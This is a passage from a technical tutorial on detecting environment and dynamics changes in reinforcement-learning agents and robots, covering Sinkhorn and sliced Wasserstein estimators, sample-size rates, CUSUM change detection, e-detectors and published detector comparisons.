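2. Set uᵢ = aᵢ / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼvⱼ, which makes the rows of the plan add up to the reference weights.
3. Set vⱼ = bⱼ / Σᵢ Kᵢⱼuᵢ, which makes the columns add up to the deployed weights but disturbs the rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns are both close enough.

For the clean and dusty floors, ε = 0.434 cells gives round values of K: 1 for staying put, 0.1 for moving one cell and 0.01 for moving two. After one round, the rows add up to 0.180, 0.753 and 0.067, compared with targets of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. After eight rounds, all three are within 0.001 of their targets. The final plan moves probability by 0.255 cells on average, more than the minimum of 0.2, because smoothing adds unnecessary moves.

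Each round consists of matrix multiplications, which take on the order of n² operations and run quickly on graphics processors. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, scaled the method to batches of a million samples. A smaller ε gives a more accurate answer but requires more rounds and can make the arithmetic fail. With ε = 0.01 cells, the K for a 10-cell lurch is exp(−1000), which a computer normally rounds to zero, and the algorithm may then divide by zero. Peyré and Cuturi recommend working with logarithms to avoid this.

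### Removing the bias from smoothing

The smoothed cost of moving a distribution onto itself is not zero, so a monitor that used it would report a distance between two identical systems. *Debiaser Beware* (2022) describes this nonzero cost as an inherent bias. Feydy and colleagues show that a model trained to minimise the smoothed cost shrinks towards the middle of its target.

The usual correction subtracts half of each distribution's cost to itself. Writing OT for the smoothed cost, the result is

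S(P, Q) = OT(P, Q) − ½ OT(P, P) − ½ OT(Q, Q),

which is known as the Sinkhorn divergence. Feydy and colleagues prove that, for the usual ground metrics on a bounded space, it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. *Sinkhorn-Drifting Generative Models* (2026) uses the same formula.

| ε (cells) | Smoothed cost, reference to dust | Smoothed cost, reference to itself | Sinkhorn divergence, reference to dust |
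|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.204 | 0.006 | 0.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.064 | 0.168 |
| 0.434 | 0.371 | 0.232 | 0.087 |
| Very large | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The correction always gives zero for identical systems, but it does not recover the true distance of 0.2 cells. In this example, the corrected figure is too low by about a third of ε when ε is small. The correction works better for smooth densities and the squared W2. *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (Chizat, Roussillon and colleagues, 2020) proves that the error there is of order ε², compared with ε log(1/ε) without the correction. This allows a larger ε, which takes fewer rounds. In either case, figures computed with different values of ε are not comparable.

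### Sliced distances and critic networks

To estimate the sliced Wasserstein distance, one picks a random direction, projects every sample onto a line in that direction, and sorts the two sets of projected values to compute W1 between them. One then averages the results over many directions. With 100 directions, this takes about as much computation as sorting 200 lists. Chizat and colleagues note that the sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension, where n is the number of samples.

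The sliced distance responds less than W1 to some changes. It never exceeds W1, because projection cannot move points farther apart. If a fault shifts every sample by 10 centimetres in the same direction, W1 is 10 centimetres in any dimension, but the sliced distance averages 6.4 centimetres in two dimensions and 2.6 in ten, because random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular to the shift as the dimension grows. A few dozen random directions can also miss a change that is visible only along one direction.

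W1 can also be defined as the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, among all functions whose slope is never steeper than 1 (1-Lipschitz functions). For the five moves, f(x) = −x averages −40.4 in deployment and −50 in the reference, and the difference of 9.6 centimetres is a lower bound on the 10 found by sorting. For images or other complicated samples, one can train a neural network, called a critic, to make this difference as large as possible while keeping its slope no steeper than 1.

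As with the classifier for KL divergence, the averages should come from samples outside the critic's training data, so that the estimate averages zero when the two systems are identical. This estimate also avoids the exponentials that make the variational estimate of KL divergence unstable. However, training usually enforces the critic's slope limit of 1 only approximately, and a critic whose slope reaches 1.2 can overstate the distance by 20%. A poorly trained critic can also miss a real change.

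### How the error depends on dimension

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, give upper limits on the average W1 between a distribution and n independent samples from it. Provided that very distant outcomes are rare enough, the limit is proportional to

- n^(−1/2) in one dimension,
- n^(−1/2) log(1 + n) in two, and
- n^(−1/d) in d dimensions, for d above two.

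Halving the error therefore takes about 4 times as many samples in one dimension, 8 times as many in three and 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many in ten. In ten dimensions, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/10), which is 0.50 for a thousand samples and 0.25 for a million.

The reason is that a few samples cannot cover a large space. Fournier and Guillin divide a d-dimensional cube into about n small cubes, each with a side proportional to n^(−1/d). With n random samples, a sizeable share of the small cubes contain no sample, and much of the probability in those cubes must move a distance comparable to the cube's side to reach the nearest sample. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that choosing the n points deliberately instead of at random would not improve the rate.

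This error mostly affects the average of the estimate. The scatter around that average is much smaller. If no two outcomes are more than D apart, Weed and Bach's concentration bound for W1 is

Pr(W1 ≥ average W1 + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/D²),

where W1 is the distance between the true distribution and its n samples. The dimension does not appear. With 1,000 samples and D = 1, the distance exceeds its average by more than 0.039 in at most 5% of cases, even in ten dimensions, where the average itself may be several times as large. Repeating the measurement and getting nearly the same figure is therefore no sign that the figure is close to the truth. Fournier and Guillin also bound the probability of a large W1 directly, and Li and Martínez build their alarm threshold on that bound.

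The error also shrinks more slowly with sample size n when the two systems do not differ. For W2 above four dimensions, Chizat and colleagues prove that the plug-in error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/d) when the two distributions are a fixed distance apart, but only as n^(−1/d) when they are equal. They confirm both rates in a five-dimensional simulation.

### Which data escape the slow rate

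Weed and Bach prove that the convergence rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much lower than the number of values recorded in each sample. A camera image has thousands of pixels, but if the robot drives along one aisle under constant light, its position and heading determine nearly all of their values. *Statistical inference of convex order by Wasserstein projection* (2024) restates the result for data with bounded support.

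Clustering also speeds up convergence, up to a certain sample size. If all samples fall into m balls of radius Δ, in a space no more than 1 across, Weed and Bach show that the average W1 is at most 12√(m/n) as long as n is below m/(2Δ)². If the robot's three clusters of landings each have a radius of 1% of the size of the space, the fast rate lasts for 7,500 samples. After that, the shape of each cluster begins to matter, and the rate can slow.

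If the engineer knows that both distributions are normal, they can use a formula instead of solving the transport problem. In one dimension, W2 is the square root of the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the average stopping point moves by 4 centimetres and the standard deviation grows from 3 centimetres to 6, W2 is √(16 + 9) = 5 centimetres. Peyré and Cuturi cite a proof that, for distributions of any shape, this formula gives a lower bound on W2. It is a quick first check, but it misses changes that preserve the mean and the standard deviation.

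Without such structure, one can estimate a different quantity. The Sinkhorn divergence with a fixed ε has a sampling error that shrinks as n^(−1/2), like the sliced distance. But Chizat and colleagues warn of a tradeoff. With squared distances and a very large ε, the divergence depends only on the two means. Other estimators use the smoothness of the densities to reach better rates for W2, but they may take too much computation to be practical.

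Another option is to reduce each sample to one number before comparing. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) study drones attacked with false satellite-navigation signals. At each step they take the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent predicted for a state and the reward plus the predicted value one step later. Computing W1 between two sets of these errors requires only sorting them. It does not detect changes that leave the distribution of errors the same, such as a detour that does not reduce the reward.

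### Units, scaling and embeddings

When samples have several coordinates, the units determine how much each one counts toward the distance. If a log records position in metres and battery voltage in millivolts, an ordinary 50-millivolt fluctuation counts as much as moving the robot 50 metres, so the distance mostly reflects changes in battery voltage.

Even sensible choices can rank two faults differently by size. Suppose a worn wheel makes the robot stop 5 centimetres short every time, while a bent axle turns its final heading by 2 degrees. In the reference, the standard deviation is 5 centimetres for the stopping point and 0.5 degrees for the heading.

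| Ground metric | Worn wheel | Bent axle |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the front bumper, 50 cm from the robot's centre | 5 cm | 1.7 cm |
| Change in standard deviations of the reference | 1 | 4 |

Each fault shifts the whole distribution, so W1 is the size of the shift. The wheel fault is larger under the first metric, which suits an engineer who worries about collisions. The axle fault is larger under the second, which is better for early notice that something has broken. If the values are divided by standard deviations, these should come from the reference for both logs, because dividing each log by its own would hide a doubling of the spread.

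For images and text, the usual approach is to pass each sample through a trained neural network and measure distances between the resulting lists of numbers, called embeddings. This can make two pictures of the same aisle close. But any two samples with the same embedding are at distance zero, so a network trained to recognise shelves may give no sign of a person standing between them. Retraining the network changes all the distances, and earlier measurements are then no longer comparable. (Token-level transport between language models requires a similar choice of distance between words.)

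Adding features can also make the estimate converge more slowly. For example, eight irrelevant sensor readings added to two useful ones can turn a two-dimensional problem into a ten-dimensional one.

### Samples from one trajectory

The rates above assume independent samples, but consecutive steps of one run are often similar, as when a wet patch makes the robot slip several times in a row. Fournier and Guillin prove that the rates still hold if the correlations between steps shrink fast enough, as the steps get further apart, to have a finite sum. The constant factor is larger, because the variance of the share of samples in any region is proportional to the sum of the correlations over all pairs of steps.

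This leads to an effective sample size. If ρₖ is the correlation between values k steps apart, n steps are worth about

n / (1 + 2 Σₖ ρₖ)

independent samples. Suppose each landing repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 and is otherwise drawn afresh. Then ρₖ = 0.9ᵏ, the denominator is 19, and 1,000 steps are worth about 53 independent ones. In practice, one estimates the correlations for each feature and uses the slowest to fade.

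Keeping only every 22nd step would reduce the correlation between neighbouring samples to 0.1, but it would discard some information. It is usually better to keep all the steps and treat each block of consecutive steps as the unit of comparison. Neither method helps if a run gets stuck. If a robot enters the charging bay and stays there, each further step adds almost no information, and estimating how often this happens requires more runs.

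### Measuring the reference against itself

No general formula gives the noise accurately for a particular metric, estimator and log length. The engineer can measure it instead, by comparing the reference with itself:

1. Choose the features, the ground metric and the estimator, including ε or the number of directions, before looking at any deployment data.
2. Record the reference over several runs that cover normal variation, such as different days and loads, and cut the record into blocks as long as the deployment log will be.
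3. Compute the distance between many pairs of blocks from different runs. These distances form the noise floor. Note their average and the value that only 5% of them exceed.
4. Compute the distance between a deployment block and reference blocks of the same length, with the same settings, and see where it falls among the distances from step 3.

Shuffling the robot's steps before cutting them into blocks would spoil step 2. In the example with repeated landings, blocks of 1,000 consecutive steps are about 0.09 cells apart on a clean floor, but only 0.02 apart after shuffling, so an unchanged robot would look clearly abnormal. The pairs in step 3 share blocks, so the 190 pairs from twenty blocks give far less information than 190 independent comparisons would.

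When the robot's moves are independent, two blocks of 50 moves on a clean floor are 0.095 cells apart on average, and about one pair in twenty is at least 0.2 cells apart. A block from the dusty floor is 0.25 cells from a reference block on average, and at least 0.2 cells away about three times in four, so 50 moves are often enough to detect the dust, but not reliably. With blocks of 1,000 moves, the average distance between clean-floor blocks falls to 0.02 cells, and the dust is unmistakable.

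Reporting the measured distance and the noise floor side by side is more informative than subtracting the floor, which overcorrects. For blocks of 50 moves, subtraction would give 0.25 − 0.095, or about 0.15 cells, when the true distance is 0.2. The real change and the noise do not simply add, because once the robot stays put clearly more often, chance variation in that outcome raises the estimate about as often as it lowers it.

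If the distance is well above the floor, the transport plan helps find the cause. In the five moves at the start, 45 of the 50 centimetres come from one pair, which matches a reference move of 48 centimetres with a deployed move of 3 centimetres. The engineer can start by checking why the robot failed to grip on that move.

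## Setting an alarm for a changed environment

Comparing one deployment block with the reference shows whether that block is unusual. A monitor that runs all day repeats the comparison many times, and each repetition can raise a false alarm. If an engineer tests every block of 50 moves at the 5% level, an unchanged robot triggers an alarm about once every 1,000 moves. Each test also uses only the data from its own block, so a small change may never stand out.

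Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. They limit how often false alarms may occur, usually by setting a minimum average time before the first one in an unchanged system. They then look for the rule with the shortest detection delay, the expected number of steps between the change and the alarm.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the engineer knows the reference kernel P and also the kernel P̃ that a particular fault would produce. For a finished log, the best test adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the transitions,

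Σ ln [P̃(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)],

and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects the fault more often. The policy does not appear because its probabilities cancel, so this test does not respond if only the controller has changed.

With 50 "forward" moves and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detects the dusty floor about 98% of the time. Comparing two blocks of 50 moves by W1 detected it about 75% of the time. The W1 comparison did worse partly because its reference was itself a short log, and partly because W1 doesn't use information about how dust affects movement.

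A live monitor does not know when the change will begin, and a plain running total handles this badly. On a clean floor the log-ratio averages −0.120 per move, so after 1,000 clean moves the total is about −120. It would then take more than 750 dusty moves to bring the total back to zero. The CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum") avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

1. Start with a score W of 0.
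2. After each transition, add its log-likelihood ratio to W.
3. If W is now negative, set it back to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when W exceeds a threshold A.

W is then the largest total over every possible start of the change, or zero if every total is negative. For the dusty floor, a move that leaves the robot in place adds 1.10, a one-cell move subtracts 0.29 and an overshoot adds nothing.

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
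|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells moved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score W | 0 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.91 | 3.01 | 2.72 | 3.82 |

*Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) applies this rule to MDPs. Setting the threshold to A = ln η gives an average of at least η steps before a false alarm. For one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the threshold is 9.21. Nine failed moves in a row would bring the score that high, but four would not.

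### How long detection takes

The speed of detection depends on the information number I, the average KL divergence per time step between the changed process and the reference process. After the change, the CUSUM score rises by I per step on average, so it needs about A/I steps to reach the threshold. Tze Leung Lai proved in 1998 that no rule can do much better. As Banerjee and colleagues state the result, the shortest achievable worst-case delay is

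delay ≈ ln η / I

when the average time η to a false alarm is long, and CUSUM achieves it.

On the dusty floor, with a "forward" command at every step, I is 0.157 nats. One false alarm per 10,000 steps therefore gives a delay of 9.21/0.157, or about 59 steps. The delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so one per million steps would raise it only to 88.

The formula leaves out terms that matter when delays are short. The threshold of 9.21 is also higher than necessary in this example, so the true average time to a false alarm is several times longer than 10,000 steps. An engineer with a simulator of the reference can run the rule on it, lower the threshold until false alarms are as frequent as intended, and detect the dust somewhat sooner.

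The formula does not work for the lurch to cell 10. The robot lurches once in a hundred moves, so the first lurch takes 100 moves on average, and the alarm follows at once. The formula gives a delay of zero because the information number is infinite. If the lurch instead has a probability of one in a thousand under the reference, the information number is 0.014 nats and the delay is about 650 steps. An engineer who assigns a small probability to unseen outcomes to keep the divergence finite should therefore set a separate alarm for landings that the reference has never produced.

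Sometimes the engineer knows roughly when to expect a change, for instance because wheels of a certain type wear out at a known rate. The Shiryaev rule uses this information. It tracks a weighted sum of likelihood ratios over all possible starting times, and its average delay is close to the shortest possible for a given probability that the alarm precedes the change.

### The agent's actions affect the delay

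The information number I is an average over the state-action pairs that the agent visits, so it depends on the policy. If the robot moves forward in only a tenth of its steps, and the dust does not affect its other actions, I falls to 0.0157 nats and the delay rises to about 590 steps. Detection still takes about 59 forward moves, but the robot takes ten times as long to make them.

A policy that earns a high reward may therefore be poor at detecting change. Banerjee and colleagues address this with a second, lower threshold B. While the score is below B, the agent follows the best policy for the reference model. When the score is between B and A, the agent tests for a change by choosing, in each state, the action that maximizes the KL divergence between the two kernels. Once the score passes A, it switches to the best policy for the changed model.

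This was tested on a simulated stockroom where daily demand changes from a Poisson distribution with mean 2 to a uniform distribution. With room for 20 units, the ordinary policy has an information number of 2.56 and the most informative policy 8.45. The average cost is 4,057 for a manager who knows when the change happens, 4,980 for the ordinary CUSUM-like approach, and 4,579 for the two-threshold rule. Testing therefore removes about 43% of the extra cost of not knowing when the change happens. With room for only 10 units, the information numbers are closer (1.17 and 1.72) and testing removes about 37%.

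For the robot, suppose B is 2 and the test is to move forward at every step. The delay would then be below 200 steps instead of 590, by a rough calculation. On a clean floor, the robot would spend less than 2% of its time on these tests, because the score seldom rises above 2 by chance and the extra moves soon bring it down again. However, because the robot chooses the most informative action in its current state, it will not drive to another aisle to check the floor there.

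In some problems, the most informative policy can be identified without knowing what the change will be. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) shows that for a stockroom, this policy is to keep the shelves full. The manager can then observe nearly all demand, including demand that would go unseen if the shelves were empty.

They also give a rule for agents that know neither kernel. It applies CUSUM to the rewards and, for a change that lowers them, amounts to

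W ← max(0, W + μ₀ − R − ησ₀),

where R is the latest reward, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards before the change, and η here sets how large a drop to tolerate. This takes almost no computation, even if the states are camera images. But the rule misses any change that does not affect the average reward, such as a floor that has become slippery next to a staircase down which the robot has not yet fallen.

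### A limit on every detector

Any detector that examines a finished log divides all possible logs into those that trigger an alarm and those that do not. The detection rate is the probability of an alarm under the deployed system, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of the same event under the reference. The gap between the two rates therefore cannot exceed the total variation distance, and with Pinsker's inequality

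detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

A detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, taken in either direction between the distributions of whole logs. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, this limit is 0.1, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the change at most 15% of the time, whatever statistic or neural network it uses. An adversary may try to keep the divergence this small.

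*OT-DETECT* (Das and Ganguly, 2026) shows in a lemma that the first inequality is exact for the best test. The smallest possible sum of the missed-change and false-alarm rates is 1 − TV. The second inequality can be loose, so the true limit is often lower than the one computed from KL.

The limit also gives the minimum amount of data a detector needs. To detect 90% of changes with 5% false alarms, the total KL must be at least 2 × 0.85² = 1.445 nats in both directions. On the dusty floor, the KL in the smaller direction is 0.120 nats per move, so any method needs at least 12 moves to reach that standard.

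Collecting a longer log helps if the change persists, because the total KL keeps growing. But a live alarm is still slow to detect very small changes. If a change adds 0.02 nats over 50 steps, or 0.0004 nats per step, Lai's formula gives a delay of 23,000 steps when false alarms are limited to one per 10,000 steps. By the time the true alarm arrived, most alarms would have been false.

A small Wasserstein distance does not imply a similar limit. The finely rippled distribution from earlier has a W1 of only 0.0016 but a KL divergence of 0.307 nats per sample, so a likelihood test would need fewer samples to detect the ripple than to detect the dust.

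### When the changed model is unknown

An engineer can rarely specify P̃ in advance, so Banerjee and colleagues suggest a generalised likelihood ratio. For each possible starting time of the change, it uses the model that best fits the later data, among all those that differ from the reference by at least some minimum amount.

If we ignore that minimum, the best-fitting model for the robot's three landings uses the observed fractions. The statistic is then the number of moves since the supposed change times the plug-in estimate of KL divergence. The earlier log of 50 moves, with an estimate of 0.157 nats per move, therefore scores 7.85 nats. The rule detects dust, oil or a lurch without needing a description of them beforehand. It needs a higher threshold, though, because on a clean floor the plug-in estimate's bias adds about 1 nat to the score for any given starting time, and the search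 over starting times adds more.

#### Learning the scores from examples

If each state consists of many continuous measurements, even the likelihoods are hard to compute. Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, replace them with gradients. A neural network learns how the logarithm of the transition density changes with small changes in the next state. This gradient is easier to learn than the density because the probabilities don't have to be made to add up to 1.

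One network is trained on transitions from before the change and another on transitions from after it. The gradients they estimate, and the derivatives of those gradients, are used to compute a number for each new transition that is negative on average before the change and positive afterwards. CUSUM adds these numbers instead of log-likelihood ratios. The sum's average rise depends on the Fisher divergence, the mean squared difference between the two gradients, which takes the place of KL divergence. The Fisher divergence changes with the units of measurement, so the threshold is no longer the logarithm of a false-alarm time.

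In a simulated process with ten-dimensional states, the networks' errors were 2.0% and 3.6% of the gradients' average squared size. In the illustrated run, the change came at step 120 and the alarm 16 steps later. The researchers also prove that if extreme values are capped, the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it. The proof assumes that the process forgets its starting state at a uniform rate. The constants in the bound depend on that rate, which is hard to estimate, so the researchers used a rule of thumb for the comparison with their simulations.

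The method still needs examples of the changed environment. An engineer could collect them for a fault that is easy to stage, for example by spreading dust in a test aisle, but not for a fault that nobody has thought of.

#### Betting against every unchanged model

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, assume that neither the old distribution nor the new one is known. Their method uses e-processes, each of which can be pictured as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against a claim, such as "all the data come from distribution R". If the claim is true, the odds are fair and the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1, no matter when the betting stops, so great wealth is evidence against the claim.

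To detect a change, the detector starts a new imaginary gambler at every step for each candidate R, and adds up the wealth of all the gamblers for that R. It raises an alarm when the smallest of these totals reaches a threshold A, which means that no single distribution fits the whole log well. The average time to a false alarm is then at least A, and the probability of a false alarm within the first m steps is at most m/A. With A = 10,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 500 steps is at most 5%. Both guarantees hold for any sample size.

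The delay depends on what the gamblers know. In one version they bet only on the mean, using a limit σ on how widely single values vary. If the change comes late enough, the delay is at most about ln A divided by (μ − ν)²/(2σ²), where μ and ν are the old and new means. The robot's landings lie between 0 and 2 cells, so σ = 1 is a safe choice. Dust moves the mean from 1 to 0.8, which gives 0.02 nats per step and a delay of about 460 steps, compared with 59 for someone who knows both kernels. This version would also miss a change from the reference to landing probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, because the mean stays at 1. Saha and Ramdas show that gamblers with better betting strategies can reach the faster rate set by the actual KL divergence, under extra conditions on the distributions considered.

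A stricter version limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α. The average delay is then infinite, since a rule that may never raise an alarm on unchanged data may also never raise one after a change. The delay is still short with high probability, but it grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

None of these rules can detect a change that was present from the first step. If the floor was already dusty when the log began, dust counts as normal. The main results also assume independent samples, although an appendix covers changes in the transition matrix of a two-state Markov chain.

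### Alarms based on Wasserstein distance

Li and Martínez raise an alarm when the Wasserstein distance between a recent window of residuals and a long reference record of residuals exceeds a threshold. Residuals are the differences between a sensor's readings and the values that a filter predicts from a model of the system. Their system is linear and its equations are known. The noise can follow any distribution in which extreme values are rare enough.

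The threshold follows from the triangle inequality. Even without a change, the reference record and the recent window each differ from the true distribution of residuals by some distance. Fournier and Guillin's bound limits each distance with a chosen confidence, and the threshold is the sum of the two limits. In the simulation, the reference held 1,000 residuals and the window 100. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the limits are 0.039 and 0.119, so the threshold is 0.158. Over 10,000 steps without an attack, the detector raised an alarm at 3.68% of steps.

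This agrees with the guarantee, but false alarms on 5% of steps would mean hundreds per 10,000 steps rather than one. They would come in clusters, since neighbouring windows share 99 of their 100 residuals. With the same constants, reducing the rate to one in 10,000 steps would require a threshold of about 0.183, which is not much higher.

The guarantee is weaker for the detector's sensitivity. By the same triangle inequality, the detector is guaranteed to raise an alarm, with 95% confidence, only if a change moves the distribution of residuals by more than twice the threshold, or 0.316. Smaller changes may or may not trigger one. Most of the threshold comes from the window's limited size, so a window of 400 residuals would lower it to about 0.1, but would take longer to fill with data from after the change. The constants in the bound depend on the noise, and an engineer who does not know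 its distribution has to estimate them from a large sample. The guarantee also assumes that residuals are independent, and it weakens quickly if each one has many components.

#### Planning for the least favourable case

OT-DETECT uses Wasserstein distance to design a test, not as the alarm statistic. Das and Ganguly start with two samples of residuals, one from normal operation and one recorded during attacks. They place an ambiguity set around each sample, containing all distributions within a chosen W1 distance of it. A linear program then finds the pair of distributions, one from each set, that is hardest to tell apart in total variation.

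W1 suits this purpose because two samples of continuous measurements almost never share a value. If the samples are treated as the full distributions, their total variation distance is 1 and their KL divergence is infinite, which would mean that a single residual could identify an attack with certainty. The ambiguity sets remove this false confidence by letting probability move between nearby recorded values.

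The hardest pair still consists of isolated points, so the method blurs each point with a Gaussian bell curve and uses the log-ratio of the two smooth densities as the score in a CUSUM rule. It was tested on a simulation of four connected water tanks, with 150 normal and 100 attacked residuals. It detected weak attacks with Gaussian noise about as fast as a CUSUM rule designed for such noise. It was faster than that rule against stronger attacks and when the attack included non-Gaussian noise.

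The width of the blur has a large effect on both false alarms and delay. With one type of attack and a threshold of 10, a width of 0.1 gave a false alarm in every run. A width of 0.5 gave false alarms before the attack in 8% of runs and an average delay of 20 steps. A width of 1 removed the false alarms but raised the average delay to 536 steps.

Das and Ganguly prove an upper limit on the probability of a false alarm within T steps, but it is too loose to set a practical threshold. If the score's random part has a scale of 1 at each step, guaranteeing a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over 1,000 steps requires a threshold of 172. They chose the thresholds in their main experiments by simulation. They describe the method as independent of the attacker's strategy. It does not require equations for the attack, but it does require recorded attacks, and it is not guaranteed to detect an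 attack unlike those in the sample.

### Surprise in a learned world model

Some agents already contain a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next in their environment, often through a compact description of its state. At each step, the network produces one distribution for this description before the new observation arrives and another afterwards. The KL divergence of the second from the first, often called surprise, measures how much the observation changed the prediction. Many such agents compute this quantity during training, so a monitor can use it with little extra computation.

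If the observation reveals the robot's cell exactly, the surprise is −ln P(landing). A one-cell move gives 0.22 nats, and either of the other two landings gives 2.30. The average is 0.64 nats on a clean floor and 1.05 on a dusty one.

A second prediction, made with the network's memory erased, provides a bound on normal surprise without calibration data. In a familiar environment, memory should improve the prediction. If an observation is more surprising with memory than without it, what the network learned about the recent past has become misleading, and the monitor raises an alarm. In an aisle of 100 cells, a robot with no memory of its position might give each cell a probability of 1/100, for a surprise of 4.61 nats. The lurch to cell 10 exceeds this if the world model gives it a probability below 1/100. The dust never does, because its landings are all fairly ordinary and only their frequencies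 have changed, so detecting it requires an average over many steps.

A change in the environment or agent can also lower the average surprise. A robot that has stopped overshooting, with landing probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0, has an average surprise of 0.43 nats, which is lower than normal. A monitor that checks only for high values would treat this change as an improvement.

### How detectors compare on reinforcement-learning tasks

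The largest recent comparison supports using such one-model scores. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander, several walking robots and the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each task and introduced a fault a third of the way through each run.

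The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a score from after the fault is higher than a score from a clean run, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing. Each comparison uses scores from the same time step of two runs with the same random seed, one with the fault and one without, because many scores drift upwards during any run. Eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect a fault when the later part of clean runs was labelled as faulty.

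Their own detector, ACTI, trains two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other reconstructs the current state from the next. At each time step, ACTI takes the difference between the two log-likelihoods and measures how far it is, in either direction, from its normal value for that step. It then averages these deviations over 20 steps. A simplified version, ACTI-Forward, uses only the first network.

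| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI-Forward | Likelihood of the next state | about 0.960 | about 9 |
| ACTI | Forward and backward likelihood | 0.958 | 11.1 |
| PEDM | Prediction error of several networks | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| Forward reconstruction | Prediction error of one network | 0.911 | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | Features of recent time series | 0.905 | 46.4 |
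| Mahalanobis distance | Distance of the state from the normal average | 0.827 | 53.1 |
| State CUSUM | Accumulated deviations of each measurement | 0.740 | 182.5 |

The difference in AUROC between the first two detectors is not statistically significant, but ACTI-Forward raises the alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend it over their more elaborate design. ACTI-Forward computes only the reference half of a log-likelihood ratio, so it does not need a model of the fault. ACTI takes 1.7 microseconds per transition and PEDM takes 222, so the better results do not come from more computation.

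Simple processing produced much of the improvement. At a middle level of fault severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of 1 raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and added four steps to the delay. Measuring normal values separately for each time step raised the AUROC by 0.009 and shortened the delay by 16 steps. On Breakout, counting deviations in both directions gave an AUROC of 0.922, while looking only for high or only for low values did about as well as guessing (0.491 and 0.548).

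The state CUSUM accumulates deviations in each measurement without regard to the previous state or the action, so it ignores the transition kernel. Its low score is therefore not evidence against the CUSUM rule described above. The delays are also short because the thresholds are low enough that every detector in the table raised an alarm at about 5% of clean steps. If the robot were allowed a false alarm every 20 steps, Lai's formula would give a delay of 19 steps instead of 59.

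None of the fifteen detectors computes a Wasserstein distance or estimates a KL divergence directly, so the comparison does not rank the two distances. It also gives limited evidence about changed dynamics, because the main results cover only the four faults that the researchers could produce reliably in all six tasks. Three corrupt the recorded observations (noise, missing values and a sudden shift), and the fourth is a stuck actuator. Faults that rescale the dynamics met that standard in only three tasks. Delayed observations were hard to detect because an old observation still looks normal, and ACTI's AUROC for them was about 0.68 on two tasks.

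#### Edit distance between paths

Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, write each run as a string of visited states and measure its Levenshtein distance from the ideal path, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the run into that path. This method doesn't require estimating any probabilities. A change in the environment should alter the average distance.

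They tested this in a maze of 25 cells where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and sideways otherwise. To simulate a change, they added random noise to the transition probabilities at four levels, from 0.1 to 0.4, and generated 1,000 runs at each level. The average Levenshtein distance differed significantly from its value in the unchanged maze at all four levels. Dynamic time warping, which allows for differences in speed, and two other measures did not detect the change at the lowest level. No measure showed a difference between two sets of runs from the unchanged maze.

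However, the averages do not measure how large the change is. The Levenshtein distance was 2.65 in the unchanged maze and 2.75, 2.19, 3.05 and 2.73 at the four noise levels, so the robot stayed closer to its ideal path at the second noise level than in the unchanged maze. The significance levels are probably also too optimistic, because the test treats overlapping stretches of path from the same run as independent.

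Lee and Shim's measure gives a lower bound on the W1 between two distributions of runs when the ground metric is edit distance. Under that metric, the number of edits between a run and a fixed path is a 1-Lipschitz function of the run, so the two distributions' average edit counts differ by at most W1. The bound takes little computation because it doesn't require solving a transport problem. It can be far below the true W1, since runs that stray from the ideal path in a new direction may need just as many edits as before.

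The maze experiment doesn't show whether the measure works better than KL or Wasserstein distance, because it was compared only with other measures of the same kind. With 25 cells and 1,000 runs, counting transitions would also have been practical and would have shown which cells had changed.

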